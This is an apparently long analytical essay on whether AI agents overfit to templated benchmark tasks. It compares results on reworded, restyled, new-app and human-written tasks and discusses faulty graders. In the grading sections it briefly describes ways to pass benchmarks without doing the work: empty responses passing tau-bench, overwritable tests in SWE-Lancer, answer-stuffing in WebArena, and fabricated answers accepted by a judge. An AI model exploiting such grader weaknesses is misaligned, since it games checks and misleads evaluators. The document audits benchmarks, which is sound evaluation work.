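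Replacing object names with synonyms causes most of the drop. When the names stayed the same and only the rest of the sentence changed, PPO-7B's success rate fell from 86.0% to 73.5% and GiGPO-7B's from 95.8% to 89.2%. Adding detail to the names lowered GiGPO-7B's rate only slightly further, but using synonyms lowered it to 12.1%. Among the changes to how the action was worded, questions and hints reduced success the most. This is perhaps understandable, since "is the book in the sidetable yet?" could be a request for information.

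ALFWorld-Para was built to cover a taxonomy evenly rather than to sample what users write, and its overall figures depend on that choice. Ten of the 29 types include a synonym, so about 34% of the instructions contain one. GiGPO-7B averages 12.1% on those instructions and 87.9% on the rest. If users chose a synonym in one request out of ten, its expected success rate would be 0.9 × 87.9 + 0.1 × 12.1, or about 80%. The same calculation gives Mistral Small 3 about 71%. Mistral would then be nine points behind, although it is two points ahead on the benchmark's own mix. We would need a sample of real requests to know which mix is more realistic.

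The rewordings are also templated, because software made them by inserting object names into sentence frames. An agent trained on these frames and synonyms could probably learn them too. The crowd workers' goals are closer to the messy language a deployed agent would face, while ALFWorld-Para is more useful for identifying which kind of change causes failures.

### Knowing the word but leaving the object

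Training on a narrow vocabulary did not make the models forget other words, so forgetting does not explain their failures with synonyms. Kim, Song and colleagues gave each model a synonym from the benchmark and the full list of 82 names that ALFWorld uses for objects and furniture, and asked which name it matched. After training, the 7-billion-parameter models were right nearly 80% of the time, about the same as before, while guessing would be right 1.2% of the time.

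Kim, Song and colleagues next checked whether the agents were failing to find the object. They looked at every step where the target was in view but not yet picked up, and counted how often the agent took it at that step. The trained agents did so more than 90% of the time with the original names, but between 20% and 56% of the time with synonyms. For example, an agent asked for a novel would often see "book 1" on a desk and leave it there.

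It is sometimes reasonable for the agent to pass over a book when asked for a novel, because it discovers the room piece by piece and an unopened drawer might contain something labelled "novel". The vocabulary test removed this uncertainty by showing every name at once. During a task, the agent has to decide whether the user meant the book it can see or whether to keep looking. Training on templates gives it no practice at this decision, because the word in the request always matches a label in the room exactly.

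If that is the problem, an agent should recover when something else makes the decision. Kim, Song and colleagues wrote a small program that compares the user's word with the labels seen so far and picks the closest in meaning. It then estimates the probability *p* that an object not yet seen would be a worse match. With *k* places still unopened, it estimates the chance that the current match will remain the best as *p* to the power *k*. If *p* is 0.9, that chance is 35% with ten places left and 81% with two, so the program becomes more likely to commit to a match as the agent explores. Once it commits, it replaces "novel" with "book" in the instruction, leaving the model's parameters unchanged.

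With this help, GiGPO-7B's success on synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%, and its overall rate from 61.8% to 77.4%. Every trained agent improved on synonyms, by 17.5 to 49.1 points. This is the best evidence that the agents already had the household skills and failed because of the words. GiGPO-7B still falls short of its roughly 89% success rate with the original names, but the program sometimes waits too long or picks the wrong object, which may explain some of the gap.

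Whether this is template-specific overfitting depends on how well the same model did before training. Synonyms also hurt models that had never trained on ALFWorld, so part of the loss comes from the reworded requests being harder. Training with StraTA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success by 67 points with the original object names, from 22.5% to 89.6%, but by fewer than 11 points with synonyms, from 4.4% to 15.0%. Most of the gain from training therefore depended on the benchmark's own object names, and that part of the loss fits the definition of overfitting.

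The agents depended much less on the fixed words of the templates than on the object names in the slots. They could handle "could you put" in place of "put", but not "novel" in place of "book". ALFWorld fills its slots from a fixed list of names and labels the objects in the rooms with the same names, so an agent can do much of a task by matching identical words. Tests with new slot values or new templates would not expose this reliance if the names still came from that list.

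The pattern was similar in a second simulation, ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science tasks. Four trained agents averaged 50.9 points on the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the action changed, and 29.9 with synonyms. All these results come from open models with at most 24 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the strongest current models would lose. The largest of the models tested had the smallest relative drop.

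### Restyled requests to coding agents

The coding benchmark SWE-bench and its successors take their tasks from reports that people wrote about real software rather than from templates, but the wording can still be unrepresentative of how developers talk to coding agents. GitHub reports tend to be long and formal, whereas a developer using an agent may type one casual line. *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, turned formal reports into chat-style requests, using patterns from real conversations between developers and agents.

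A conversion like that changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a drop. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these changes in *RealSWE*. They first examined 718 real requests to coding agents and found that 88% described only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark's reports. They also found that 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the reports were formal.

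They then took 381 benchmark tasks and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to sort each report's sentences by the kind of information they held and to rewrite them in a casual style. This let them change style and content independently while keeping the code and the grading tests the same. They chose the mix of shortened requests to match the real ones, a step that ALFWorld-Para lacks.

All seven models in the study did worse on the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. The losses ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, though only half a point separated it from third.

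Kim, Gwon and colleagues found that changing only the style of a task description, while keeping all its information, had almost no effect on success rates. The average change across four models was zero for bug fixes and a loss of 1.8 points for new features, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant. But removing the statement of what the software should do instead of failing lowered success on bug fixes by 8.0 points, and all four models did worse. Removing the steps for reproducing the bug and the details of the user's system made no consistent difference.

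Shortening a request can change the task as well as the wording. A developer who writes "this crashes on empty input, fix it" leaves the agent to work out whether the program should return nothing, show a warning or ask again. A wrong guess does not show that the agent has overfitted to formal reports. Testers can easily remove such details by accident when they make requests more natural. A control that changes the style but keeps every fact would show whether the wording itself affects the success rate.

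RealSWE's restyled requests kept code, error messages and file names exactly as they were, so these results don't show that coding agents can handle synonyms. The requests resemble the ALFWorld rewordings that kept the object names, which did far less harm than the synonyms. RealSWE did not test requests that call a function by a different name from the one in the code, which would be closer to asking for a novel in a room that contains a book.

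### A small effect in ManagerBench

Rewording sometimes changes very little. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives models management scenarios with two options, one that meets a business goal but harms people and one that avoids the harm but hurts the business. In a parallel set of scenarios, the harm is only to furniture and other cheap objects, to reveal models that avoid even trivial harm. Language models generated the scenarios from combinations of industry, type of harm and other settings, so the results might depend on how those models tend to phrase things.

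Simhi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword the business goal in each scenario, then retested four models. The largest change was about five points, in how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harming people. For the other three models, neither score changed by much more than one point. Changing the substance of the instruction had a larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence stressing that the goal mattered most, some models became less safe by more than ten points.

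The check supports the benchmark's main findings, but it was a mild test. It reworded only the goal, not the scenario or the two options, and a model could often choose between the options without reading the goal closely. The model also had to make only one choice, whereas an ALFWorld agent may take dozens of steps and can spend them all searching if it fails to connect "novel" with "book" at the start. ManagerBench's stable results are therefore weak evidence that agents in general tolerate rewording. Together with the coding results, they do suggest that rewording doesn't always cause large drops, and that such drops are most likely when a request no longer shares its key words with the environment.

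### Goals that no rewording can reach

Even a perfect result on a wording test applies only to the goals the templates already contain. Whatever words they used, the crowd workers were always asking the agent to put an object in a certain place, sometimes after cleaning, heating or cooling it, or to look at it under a lamp. ALFWorld excludes the ALFRED tasks that involve slicing objects or carrying them in containers such as bowls. Paraphrasing the remaining goals will never produce a request to cut up an apple and bring it in a bowl, or to get the kitchen ready for breakfast, which would require deciding what belongs on the table.

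An agent could understand every way of asking for a clean mug on a shelf and still fail when the user wants something else. To test for that, people have to write new goals, each with its own starting state and check for success. The results are then harder to interpret than those of the wording test, because the task is no longer held constant.

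## Comparing templated tasks with new tasks written by people

Testers could collect new tasks for WorkBench by showing office workers its databases and tools and asking for requests they would really make. The tools and interface would stay the same, but the new tasks might still differ from the templated ones in difficulty and in the mix of jobs they cover.

Differences in coverage alone can produce a gap. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of calendar tasks and 40% of website-analytics tasks, however people word them. If the templates supply equal numbers of each, its success rate is 65%. If the office workers ask about analytics four times as often as about calendars, its rate on their tasks is 50%, a gap of 15 points even though the agent has not overfitted to anything. Differences in difficulty can also produce one, because people who write tasks to test an agent often look for hard ones.

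A second agent that had no chance to overfit helps separate these causes. Suppose an agent tuned on the templates falls from 80% to 55% on the new tasks, while a general-purpose agent falls from 60% to 45%. The second agent's 15-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the new tasks are, so the other 10 points of the first agent's drop may come from overfitting. The estimate is rough, as it was with GPT-5.5 in MAG, and it can be too low if the second agent rarely succeeds on the templated tasks, because its success rate can't fall far. Human success rates on both sets are another check on difficulty.

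### Expert and machine-made tasks in Q-DevBench

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks from human experts with tasks from software in the same environment. Its benchmark, Q-DevBench, tests coding agents on experiments in condensed-matter physics, which studies solids and similar materials. The agent operates virtual instruments that replay recorded measurements, then analyses the data it collects. In one task, it must scan the surface of a chromium oxide crystal, count the flat terraces and measure the height of the steps between them. A language model marks each attempt from 0 to 4 against a rubric for that task.

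Experimental physicists contributed 37 tasks, each with a prompt, a rubric and recorded data. Cai and colleagues then used an automated pipeline to make 47 more, which they call semi-synthetic. Nine agent configurations attempted both sets, averaging 1.88 on the physicists' tasks and 3.07 on the semi-synthetic ones.

The pipeline does not fill slots in templates, although that result looks like what one would expect from agents that had overfitted to them. People choose a physics paper and its data. A language model summarises the paper's goal, methods and claims, and the pipeline picks a scientific question from the summary. It then selects one portion of the data, sets out what that portion can and cannot support, and produces the prompt, reference answer and rubric. A physicist reviews the finished task. Although a model composed the tasks, each has its own goal and wording, with no fixed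 sentence pattern for an agent to learn.

Cai and colleagues think the generated tasks are easier because they need a narrower analysis and fewer expert judgements over several steps. Their other results fit this explanation, since tasks that need less analysis leave out much of what the agents get wrong. On the experts' tasks, the agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for running instruments and collecting data, depending on the configuration, but 28% to 46% of the criteria for analysis.

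Two other differences may have raised scores on the generated tasks. Those tasks all come from published papers, which the models could have read in training, whereas 17 of the experts' 37 tasks use no public dataset. The rubrics also differ from task to task, and work of the same quality scores higher under a rubric with fewer or looser requirements. Cai and colleagues therefore treat the generated set as evidence that they can produce more tasks, not as an extension of the experts' set.

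The four Claude models, which all ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, ranked in the same order on both sets, so the easier tasks still gave some information about which model was better. That evidence is limited, because two random orderings of four models match one time in 24, and on the experts' tasks only the strongest and weakest configurations differ by more than chance would explain.

### New templates and new apps on Android

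Rawles and colleagues' agent completed about 30% of AndroidWorld's phone tasks in 2024. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 9 November 2026 the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, compared with a human baseline of 80%.

Favreau and colleagues' system divides each task among five LLM agents, which plan, track progress, read the screen, decide and act. They developed it on AndroidWorld, then tested it with three new sets of slot values. It completed an average of 98.0% of the tasks per run, and completed every task in at least one run. However, the new values didn't change the templates' wording, and a few of the system's improvements take effect only when the goal contains certain wording. Those improvements might not help when someone phrases a request differently.

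On MobileMiniWoB++, a benchmark not used during development, the final version of the system scored 7.1 points higher than the initial one, whereas on AndroidWorld the average rose from 83.2% to 98.0%. Some of the improvement seems to have carried over, but how much is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 7.1-point gain runs from −0.5 to 14.7.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents AnyAppBench, a benchmark that can show whether agents depend on AndroidWorld's templates or on its apps. It has 100 templates in ten categories, such as calendars, contacts and clocks. Of the templates, 48 keep the goal of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new, such as adding a world clock or making a to-do item repeat. Each template runs in the app that AndroidWorld uses for that category and in several new apps that do the same job, with 11 original apps and 41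 new ones in total. The instruction, slot values and success condition are the same in every app, and a person confirmed that each task is possible in each app with the agent's six basic actions.

If agents had overfitted to AndroidWorld's templates, they should do worse on the new templates even in the familiar apps. The table gives the average for all 13 agents and the results for five of them, with every app weighted equally.

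| Agent | AndroidWorld templates, original apps | New templates, original apps | AndroidWorld templates, new apps | New templates, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 agents | 46.0% | 45.2% | 32.7% | 31.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 79.0% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 66.6% | 41.8% | 47.8% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 48.9% | 34.2% | 34.5% | 27.7% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 32.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
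| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 23.2% | 28.6% | 19.1% |

On average, changing the template in a familiar app lowered success rates by less than one point. Changing the app lowered them by 13.3 points for the AndroidWorld templates and 13.8 for the new ones. Tran and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from the apps and not from how the tasks were written. For the average agent, this is good evidence against overfitting to templates. However, the new tasks are templated too, so the results do not show how the agents would handle requests that people write one at a time.

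It also doesn't prove that the agents overfitted to the original apps. A person confirmed that the tasks are possible in the new apps, but not that they are equally easy. When Tran and colleagues gave five of the agents a list of steps written without reference to any app, success rose by 3.2 points in five categories and fell by 3.5 in the other five. Knowing what to do was apparently not the main obstacle. The agents still had to find the right controls on an unfamiliar screen.

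UI Voyager-4B is an important exception that the average doesn't show. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of tasks from AndroidWorld's templates and 23.2% of tasks from the new templates, a difference of 30.7 points. With about 50 templates in each group, chance could easily produce a ten-point difference, but a 30-point difference is much less likely.

The new templates do not seem to be harder in general. In the original apps, the five general-purpose models that worked without a separate program to locate controls did about four points better on the new templates, on average. The five models trained to operate screens did 5.6 points worse, but only because of UI Voyager. The other four averaged slightly better on the new templates. UI Voyager's drop is consistent with overfitting to the original templates. Tran and colleagues note that developers had tuned several of the agents on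 AndroidWorld's templates, but also warn that the training data of most such models is unknown.

The strongest agent AnyAppBench tested reached 81.1% on AndroidWorld's templates in the original apps, so its results don't show how the systems at 100% would do. Scores from the two benchmarks are also not directly comparable. Favreau and colleagues give 73.3% as Mobile-Agent-v3's score on AndroidWorld, well above the 48.9% in the table. Still, a high score in familiar apps did not prevent a large drop in new ones. Of the 13 agents, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored highest in the familiar apps and also lost the most when the app changed, 29.0 points on AndroidWorld's templates.

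### The dispute over WebVoyager

The best-known argument that benchmark scores exaggerate what agents can do concerns web browsing. By early 2025, OpenAI and the developers of the open-source agent Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark, OpenAI for its agent Operator. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and had people judge six agents on it. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four, including Browser Use, scored between 28.0% and 30.7%.

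GPT-4 Turbo generated the tasks in *WebVoyager*, so they are neither templated nor human-written. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) rewrote some tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web, and gave them to the model as examples. They checked the new tasks by hand and added good ones to the pool of examples for the next round.

Most of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks come from Mind2Web, where crowd workers wrote the tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues checked 650 of those and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions because websites had changed. They kept 167, rewrote 24, took 34 from an updated collection and wrote 75 new ones.

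Who wrote the tasks is only one of the differences between the two sets of results.

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | GPT-4 Turbo, with human checks | Mostly people |
| Websites | 15 | 136 |
| Search engine | Available to the original agent | Agents told not to use Google |
| Who ran the test | Mostly the agents' developers | The benchmark's builders |
| Grader | A language model, for Browser Use's reported score | At least two people per task |
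| Success of a search-only agent | 51% | 22% |

The last row comes from a simple program that Xue, Qi and colleagues wrote to check how hard the tasks are. It searches Google once, opens a result and looks for the answer, without doing anything else on the site. They ran it on 100 tasks from each benchmark. Nobody had tuned this program to WebVoyager, so its score drops by 29 points because WebVoyager has more tasks that a quick search can solve.

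The search program solved nearly 50% of Online-Mind2Web's easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, and about the same share of WebVoyager as a whole. By that measure, WebVoyager is roughly as hard as those easy tasks. Operator succeeded on 83.1% of them and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 90.4%. Harder tasks could therefore account for most of Operator's fall from nearly 90%.

Task difficulty cannot account for all of Browser Use's fall to 30.0%. Xue, Qi and colleagues' averages for each difficulty level imply that the four weaker agents succeeded on only about 55% of the easy tasks. Grading probably explains some of the rest. Browser Use's earlier score came from WebVoyager's automatic judge, which uses the agent's final answer as well as the screenshots. When Xue, Qi and colleagues applied that judge to Browser Use's attempts on the new benchmark, its verdicts matched people's only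 71.3% of the time. It often passed attempts in which the agent had made up part of its answer.

*Emergence WebVoyager*, a later audit of the original benchmark, found ambiguous tasks and inconsistent testing procedures. It set stricter rules for both and measured Operator's success rate at 68.6%, about 20 points below the earlier report and only seven above its score on Online-Mind2Web. These results leave little of Operator's drop from the original benchmark to Online-Mind2Web to be explained by who wrote the tasks. They do not show exactly how much of the drop came from difficulty and how much from procedure, because websites change between tests and stricter rules can also make tasks harder.

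Agents have since improved greatly on the human-written tasks. In October 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported results for 12 models in two standard scaffolds, and GPT-5 had the best score, 42.3%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 92.8%. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, reported 97% for Browser Use, which had scored 30.0% a year earlier. That was also the top score on Steel.dev's results page, *Online-Mind2Web*, in April 2026.

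Small differences between these scores mean little, because they can depend on the judge. In the original study, people judged 61.3% of Operator's attempts successful. The benchmark's automatic judge passed 71.8% of the same attempts when it used GPT-4o and 58.3% when it used o4-mini. A rise from 30% to 97% is far too large to come from the choice of judge.

Agents can also overfit to human-written tasks, because developers can tune them to a fixed list of 300 tasks even if the tasks share no templates. OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on the list in the notes to its *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*. A new set of tasks written to the same standard would show whether the high scores depend on the list, as GSM1k did for school arithmetic.

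### Machine-made tasks that are harder

Generated tasks were easier in both Q-DevBench and WebVoyager, but this isn't always so. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tried to generate harder ones. They began with τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company while a language model plays the customer. People who build such benchmarks usually write the customer's story first and then work out which tool calls resolve it, whereas Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, starts from the tool calls.

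A statistical model generates sequences of tools, choosing each tool based on the previous two. A language model judges whether a real request could lead to each sequence, and the statistical model learns from those judgments. Software then groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and takes a typical one from each group. For each of these, a language model creates a customer, a request and the database records that make the sequence a correct solution. An agent must then solve the task, given a shuffled, incomplete list of the correct tool calls, to confirm that the task is solvable.

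The last step makes the task harder without changing the correct tool calls. It makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative and adds decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

Keren and colleagues made as many tasks as τ²-bench has in each area, and compared them with a corrected version of the original benchmark. They tested 11 pairings of an agent with a simulated customer. The table shows the average success rates over those pairings and the mean number of tool calls in the reference solutions. For telecoms, the number of tool calls includes only those that change something.

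| Area | Success on τ²-bench | Success on generated tasks | Tool calls in τ²-bench | Tool calls in generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 59% | 36% | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| Retail | 69% | 48% | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| Telecoms | 60% | 47% | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Success was lower on the generated tasks in 31 of the 33 comparisons. The exceptions were DeepSeek 3.1, which scored 47% on both sets of retail tasks with one of the simulated customers, and Qwen-32B, which scored three points higher on the generated telecoms tasks with the other. Faulty tasks are unlikely to be the main cause of the lower scores, because Keren and colleagues examined all 15 tasks that no pairing had solved and found them all valid.

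They suggest that high scores on τ²-bench often reflect a benchmark that has become too easy rather than a robust ability to solve tasks. The results better support the claim that the benchmark is too easy than the claim that agents lack robust ability. An agent with sound general skills would also do worse when solutions are up to four times as long and the customer is unhelpful. The final step alone made success 36% to 55% lower on the hardened tasks than on the plain versions with the same correct tool calls. All of these results could occur without the agents having overfitted to τ²-bench.

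The harder, generated tasks separated two agents that had tied on the original ones. With Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an agent using Gemini 3 Flash each completed 72% of the original airline tasks. On the generated tasks, Claude completed 64% and the Gemini agent completed 34%.

The choice of simulated customer can affect success rates as much as the choice of tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 92% of τ²-bench's retail tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer, but 69% with GPT-5.2 in that role. That 23-point difference is slightly larger than the average drop in success rate from τ²-bench's retail tasks to the generated ones. A tester who adds human-written tasks to a benchmark with a simulated customer therefore needs to use the same simulated customer for both sets.

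## Faulty instructions and graders that look like poor generalisation

An agent can do equally good work on templated and human-written tasks and still get different scores. A request may be so unclear that an agent fails despite interpreting it sensibly, and a grader may reject good work or pass bad work. Newly written tasks are especially likely to have these faults, because nobody has had time to find them.

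### How each fault moves the gap

Faulty instructions and graders increase the gap in success rate between templated and human-written tasks when they lower the rate on human-written tasks or inflate it on templated ones.

| Fault | In the templated set | In the human-written set |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request or impossible task | Lowers the gap | Raises the gap |
| Grader rejects valid work | Lowers the gap | Raises the gap |
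| Grader accepts wrong work | Raises the gap | Lowers the gap |

Suppose an agent correctly completes a share *p* of a set's tasks, and the grader rejects a share *r* of its correct results and accepts a share *a* of its incorrect ones. Its measured success rate is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. Now suppose the agent completes 60% of the tasks in both a templated set and a human-written set. If the templated set's grader accepts one failure in ten and the human-written set's grader rejects one success in ten, with no other grading errors, the measured rates are 64% and 54%. The 10-point gap is due entirely to grading errors.

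Testing a general-purpose agent on both sets reveals only part of this error. A grader that rejects one good result in ten lowers an agent's score by 8 points if the agent completes 80% of the tasks, but by 6 points if it completes 60%. The extra two points could look like overfitting in the stronger agent. False passes raise weak agents' scores most, since those agents have more failures that a grader could pass by mistake.

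### Passing by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular benchmarks using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist's two main requirements are that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill under test, and that the grader should pass an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults under the first requirement, and seven had faults under the second.

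The clearest example is τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Some of its customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the grader checks that the database has not changed, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes. Such an agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored on the airline tasks by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

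WorkBench has a similar weakness, because an idle agent would pass its no-action tasks, which are about 18% of the total. If every task in a human-written set needs an action, an idle agent would score zero there. An agent that often gives up could then score lower on the human-written set even if it had learned nothing from the templates. The checklist recommends reporting the score of an agent that does nothing, which is an easy way to expose this problem on both sets.

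Zhu and colleagues found that faulty grading in WebArena overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some graders only check that the answer contains the right text, so an agent can pass by listing everything on the page. The model that judges other answers accepts an empty reply when the task is impossible, so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark. It also accepted a travel time of 53 minutes when the reference answer was 63. These faults could widen a gap between WebArena and a human-written set by a few points, but not by 15 or 20.

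Grading errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. OSWorld is a benchmark of individually written tasks on a desktop computer, some of which use live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, because the graders checked for page elements that no longer existed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. A tester who used these tasks as a human-written set could easily mistake the lower score for poor generalisation.

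### Repairs, and faults that remain

WebArena has had the most thorough repair. *WebArena Verified* checked all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the search for matching text with stricter comparisons. The new version also no longer uses a language model as a judge, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* guide. Agents must now state what kind of action they took and whether it succeeded. An agent that reaches the right page but never retrieves the requested data could pass the original benchmark but fails the new one. An agent that runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right page also fails the new one, according to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0 rc.1* release notes.

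The repair also reduced the attempts wrongly marked as failures by about 11% for the one agent that *WebArena Verified* reports. The original graders therefore wrongly passed some attempts and wrongly failed others, so a tester can't tell whether an agent's old WebArena score is too high or too low without regrading the agent's attempts.

Repairs to τ-bench are harder to assess. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned airline set that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. The other 24 had faults such as wrong reference answers, answers that broke the airline's own rules, and dates that had already passed. The listed faults don't include tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so testers should still check for those. A later release, τ³-bench, has corrected task sets, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

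XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, reviewed graders in the benchmark that rejected valid solutions. In one task, the agent had to join two data files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with their header rows. XLANG decided that any valid way of joining them should earn full marks.

Templates can produce faults of their own, as they do in AndroidWorld. In *MAPLE*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified problems in 13 of its 116 tasks. One grader checks for a file name without the ending that the app adds automatically, and one template sometimes produces an instruction to delete recipes containing an ingredient, such as black garlic, that none of the recipes include. When they excluded the 13 tasks, their own agent's success rate rose from 76.7% to 84.5%, and a simpler agent's rose from 73.3% to 82.5%.

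Faults like these lower the templated score, so they can hide a real gap. But some of the 13 tasks are just tedious, such as opening every track in a playlist to add up the running times, and removing those makes the benchmark easier as well as fairer. Some systems score 100% on AndroidWorld, so the tasks are not all impossible. If a grader still rejects a correct note because it lacks a blank line at the end, an agent that has learned to add the line has fitted the benchmark and picked up a habit that is useless elsewhere.

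### What happens when instructions become clearer

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unclear instructions reduced agents' success on 361 OSWorld tasks. The instruction for one task is "Make Times New Roman the default Font." An agent changed the default in the open document, but the grader checked the setting for all future documents. Another task is to add a note to a slide, which could mean a comment or speaker notes.

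The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each instruction, a picture of the starting screen and the grader's code. They told it to add only the missing details that the grader checks, keep a natural tone and avoid step-by-step directions. Three models then attempted each version of every task three times.

| Model | Average success, original | Average success, clarified | All three runs succeed, original | All three runs succeed, clarified |
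|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Average success rose by 2.9 to 10.5 points. A gap measured against the original instructions would shrink by the same amount, with no change to the agents. Some models gained more than others, and Claude's lead over GPT-5 fell from 12.6 to 5.0 points.

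Clarifying an instruction can also change the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues corrected 25 of GPT-5's rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 made the task impossible and five made it too easy. In one of the 20, GPT-5 followed a misleading function name in the grader and wrote an instruction to darken a picture that the user wanted brighter. In one of the five, the task was to find the forum discussion with the most replies, and the rewritten instruction included the address of the right page.

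Some help of this kind probably remains in the results, because the researchers reviewed by hand only tasks whose success rates had changed sharply. They also kept some very detailed rewrites. One task originally asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using Google Scholar. The rewrite gave the address of LeCun's profile, listed the six columns to fill and specified which publication to choose. Success rose from 0% to 100%, but the agent no longer had to find the profile. The success-rate gains in the table are therefore better read as a rough upper limit on how much ambiguity in those instructions lowered success.

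In another case, the grader needed fixing. A user asked for the addresses of five self-service visa machines, but a bug made the grader accept only three. GPT-5 changed the request to three, and the agent went from failing every run to passing every run. The new request matches the grader but not what the user wanted.

Removing all ambiguity would also make human-written tasks less realistic, since people often leave things out. A tester who wants to keep a vague request can accept every reasonable reading of it or let the agent ask for clarification. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried something close to the second option by having a simulated user explain what was wrong after a failed attempt. With up to five retries, GPT-5's success rate reached 73.0%, compared with 64.5% when it learned only that it had failed. However, the simulated user knew what the grader checked and sometimes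 named the exact setting to change, which a real user might not know.

### Human baselines on both sets

A human baseline is the success rate of people who attempt the same tasks under the same grader. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues asked five computer science graduate students to do one task from each of 170 templates. The students completed 133 of the 170 tasks (78.24%), taking 110 seconds on average. Their success rate was 74.68% on tasks that asked for information and 81.32% on the others.

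In about half of their failures, the students misread the request (for example, giving a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time), gave only part of the answer, or left the job unfinished. The other failures were further from what the task required. A misreading can be the reader's mistake or the result of an unclear request, and it's often impossible to tell which from one person's attempt.

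To use people as a control, testers need to measure human success rates on both sets of tasks. Suppose an agent falls from 70% on templated tasks to 57% on human-written ones, while people fall from 78% to 65%. The equal drops suggest that the human-written tasks are harder, less clear or more strictly graded. If people instead score 78% on both sets, overfitting becomes a more likely explanation for the agent's drop, although some tasks may be hard only for agents. WebArena's human success rate of 78.24% is for templated tasks only, so it can't explain a gap by itself.

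The human baselines for both sets of tasks should come from the same people, or at least from people with similar experience. Zhou and colleagues note that an average user may not know what a merge request is, which is a proposal to add changes to a software project. If software students attempted the templated tasks and office workers attempted the new ones, a drop in success could be due to the change of people.

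The sample also has to be fairly large. With 170 tasks, chance can move a 78% success rate by about 6 points in either direction, and the difference between two such rates by about 9 points. The students did one task per template, so their success rate is most fairly compared with an agent's average across templates, not its average across all 812 tasks.

Having people attempt the tasks helps reveal unclear requests and overly strict graders, but it is unlikely to reveal lenient graders. Someone who does the task properly will pass whether or not the grader would also accept bad work.

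### Human-written tasks with lenient graders

Human-written tasks can also have faulty graders. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from real problem reports, concerned missing values in two columns of data. Its test covered only the case where both columns had missing values, and Zhu and colleagues show an incorrect repair that passed as a result. SWE-Lancer, another benchmark of real software work, stored its tests where agents could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work.

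The 2025 *Research Update* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with manual review on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The person who originally did each task had written its tests, which the agent could not see. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). Reviewers examined 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without changes.

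Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. One had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four ready to merge. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks.

The agent's success rate therefore fell from 38% to zero when the grader changed, even though the same people wrote the tasks. The size of that drop is uncertain, because an agent with a true success rate of 18% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 15 reviews. METR also points out that both projects have unusually high standards and that its scaffold was basic. Much software work needs less documentation, and a better scaffold might have produced more complete submissions.

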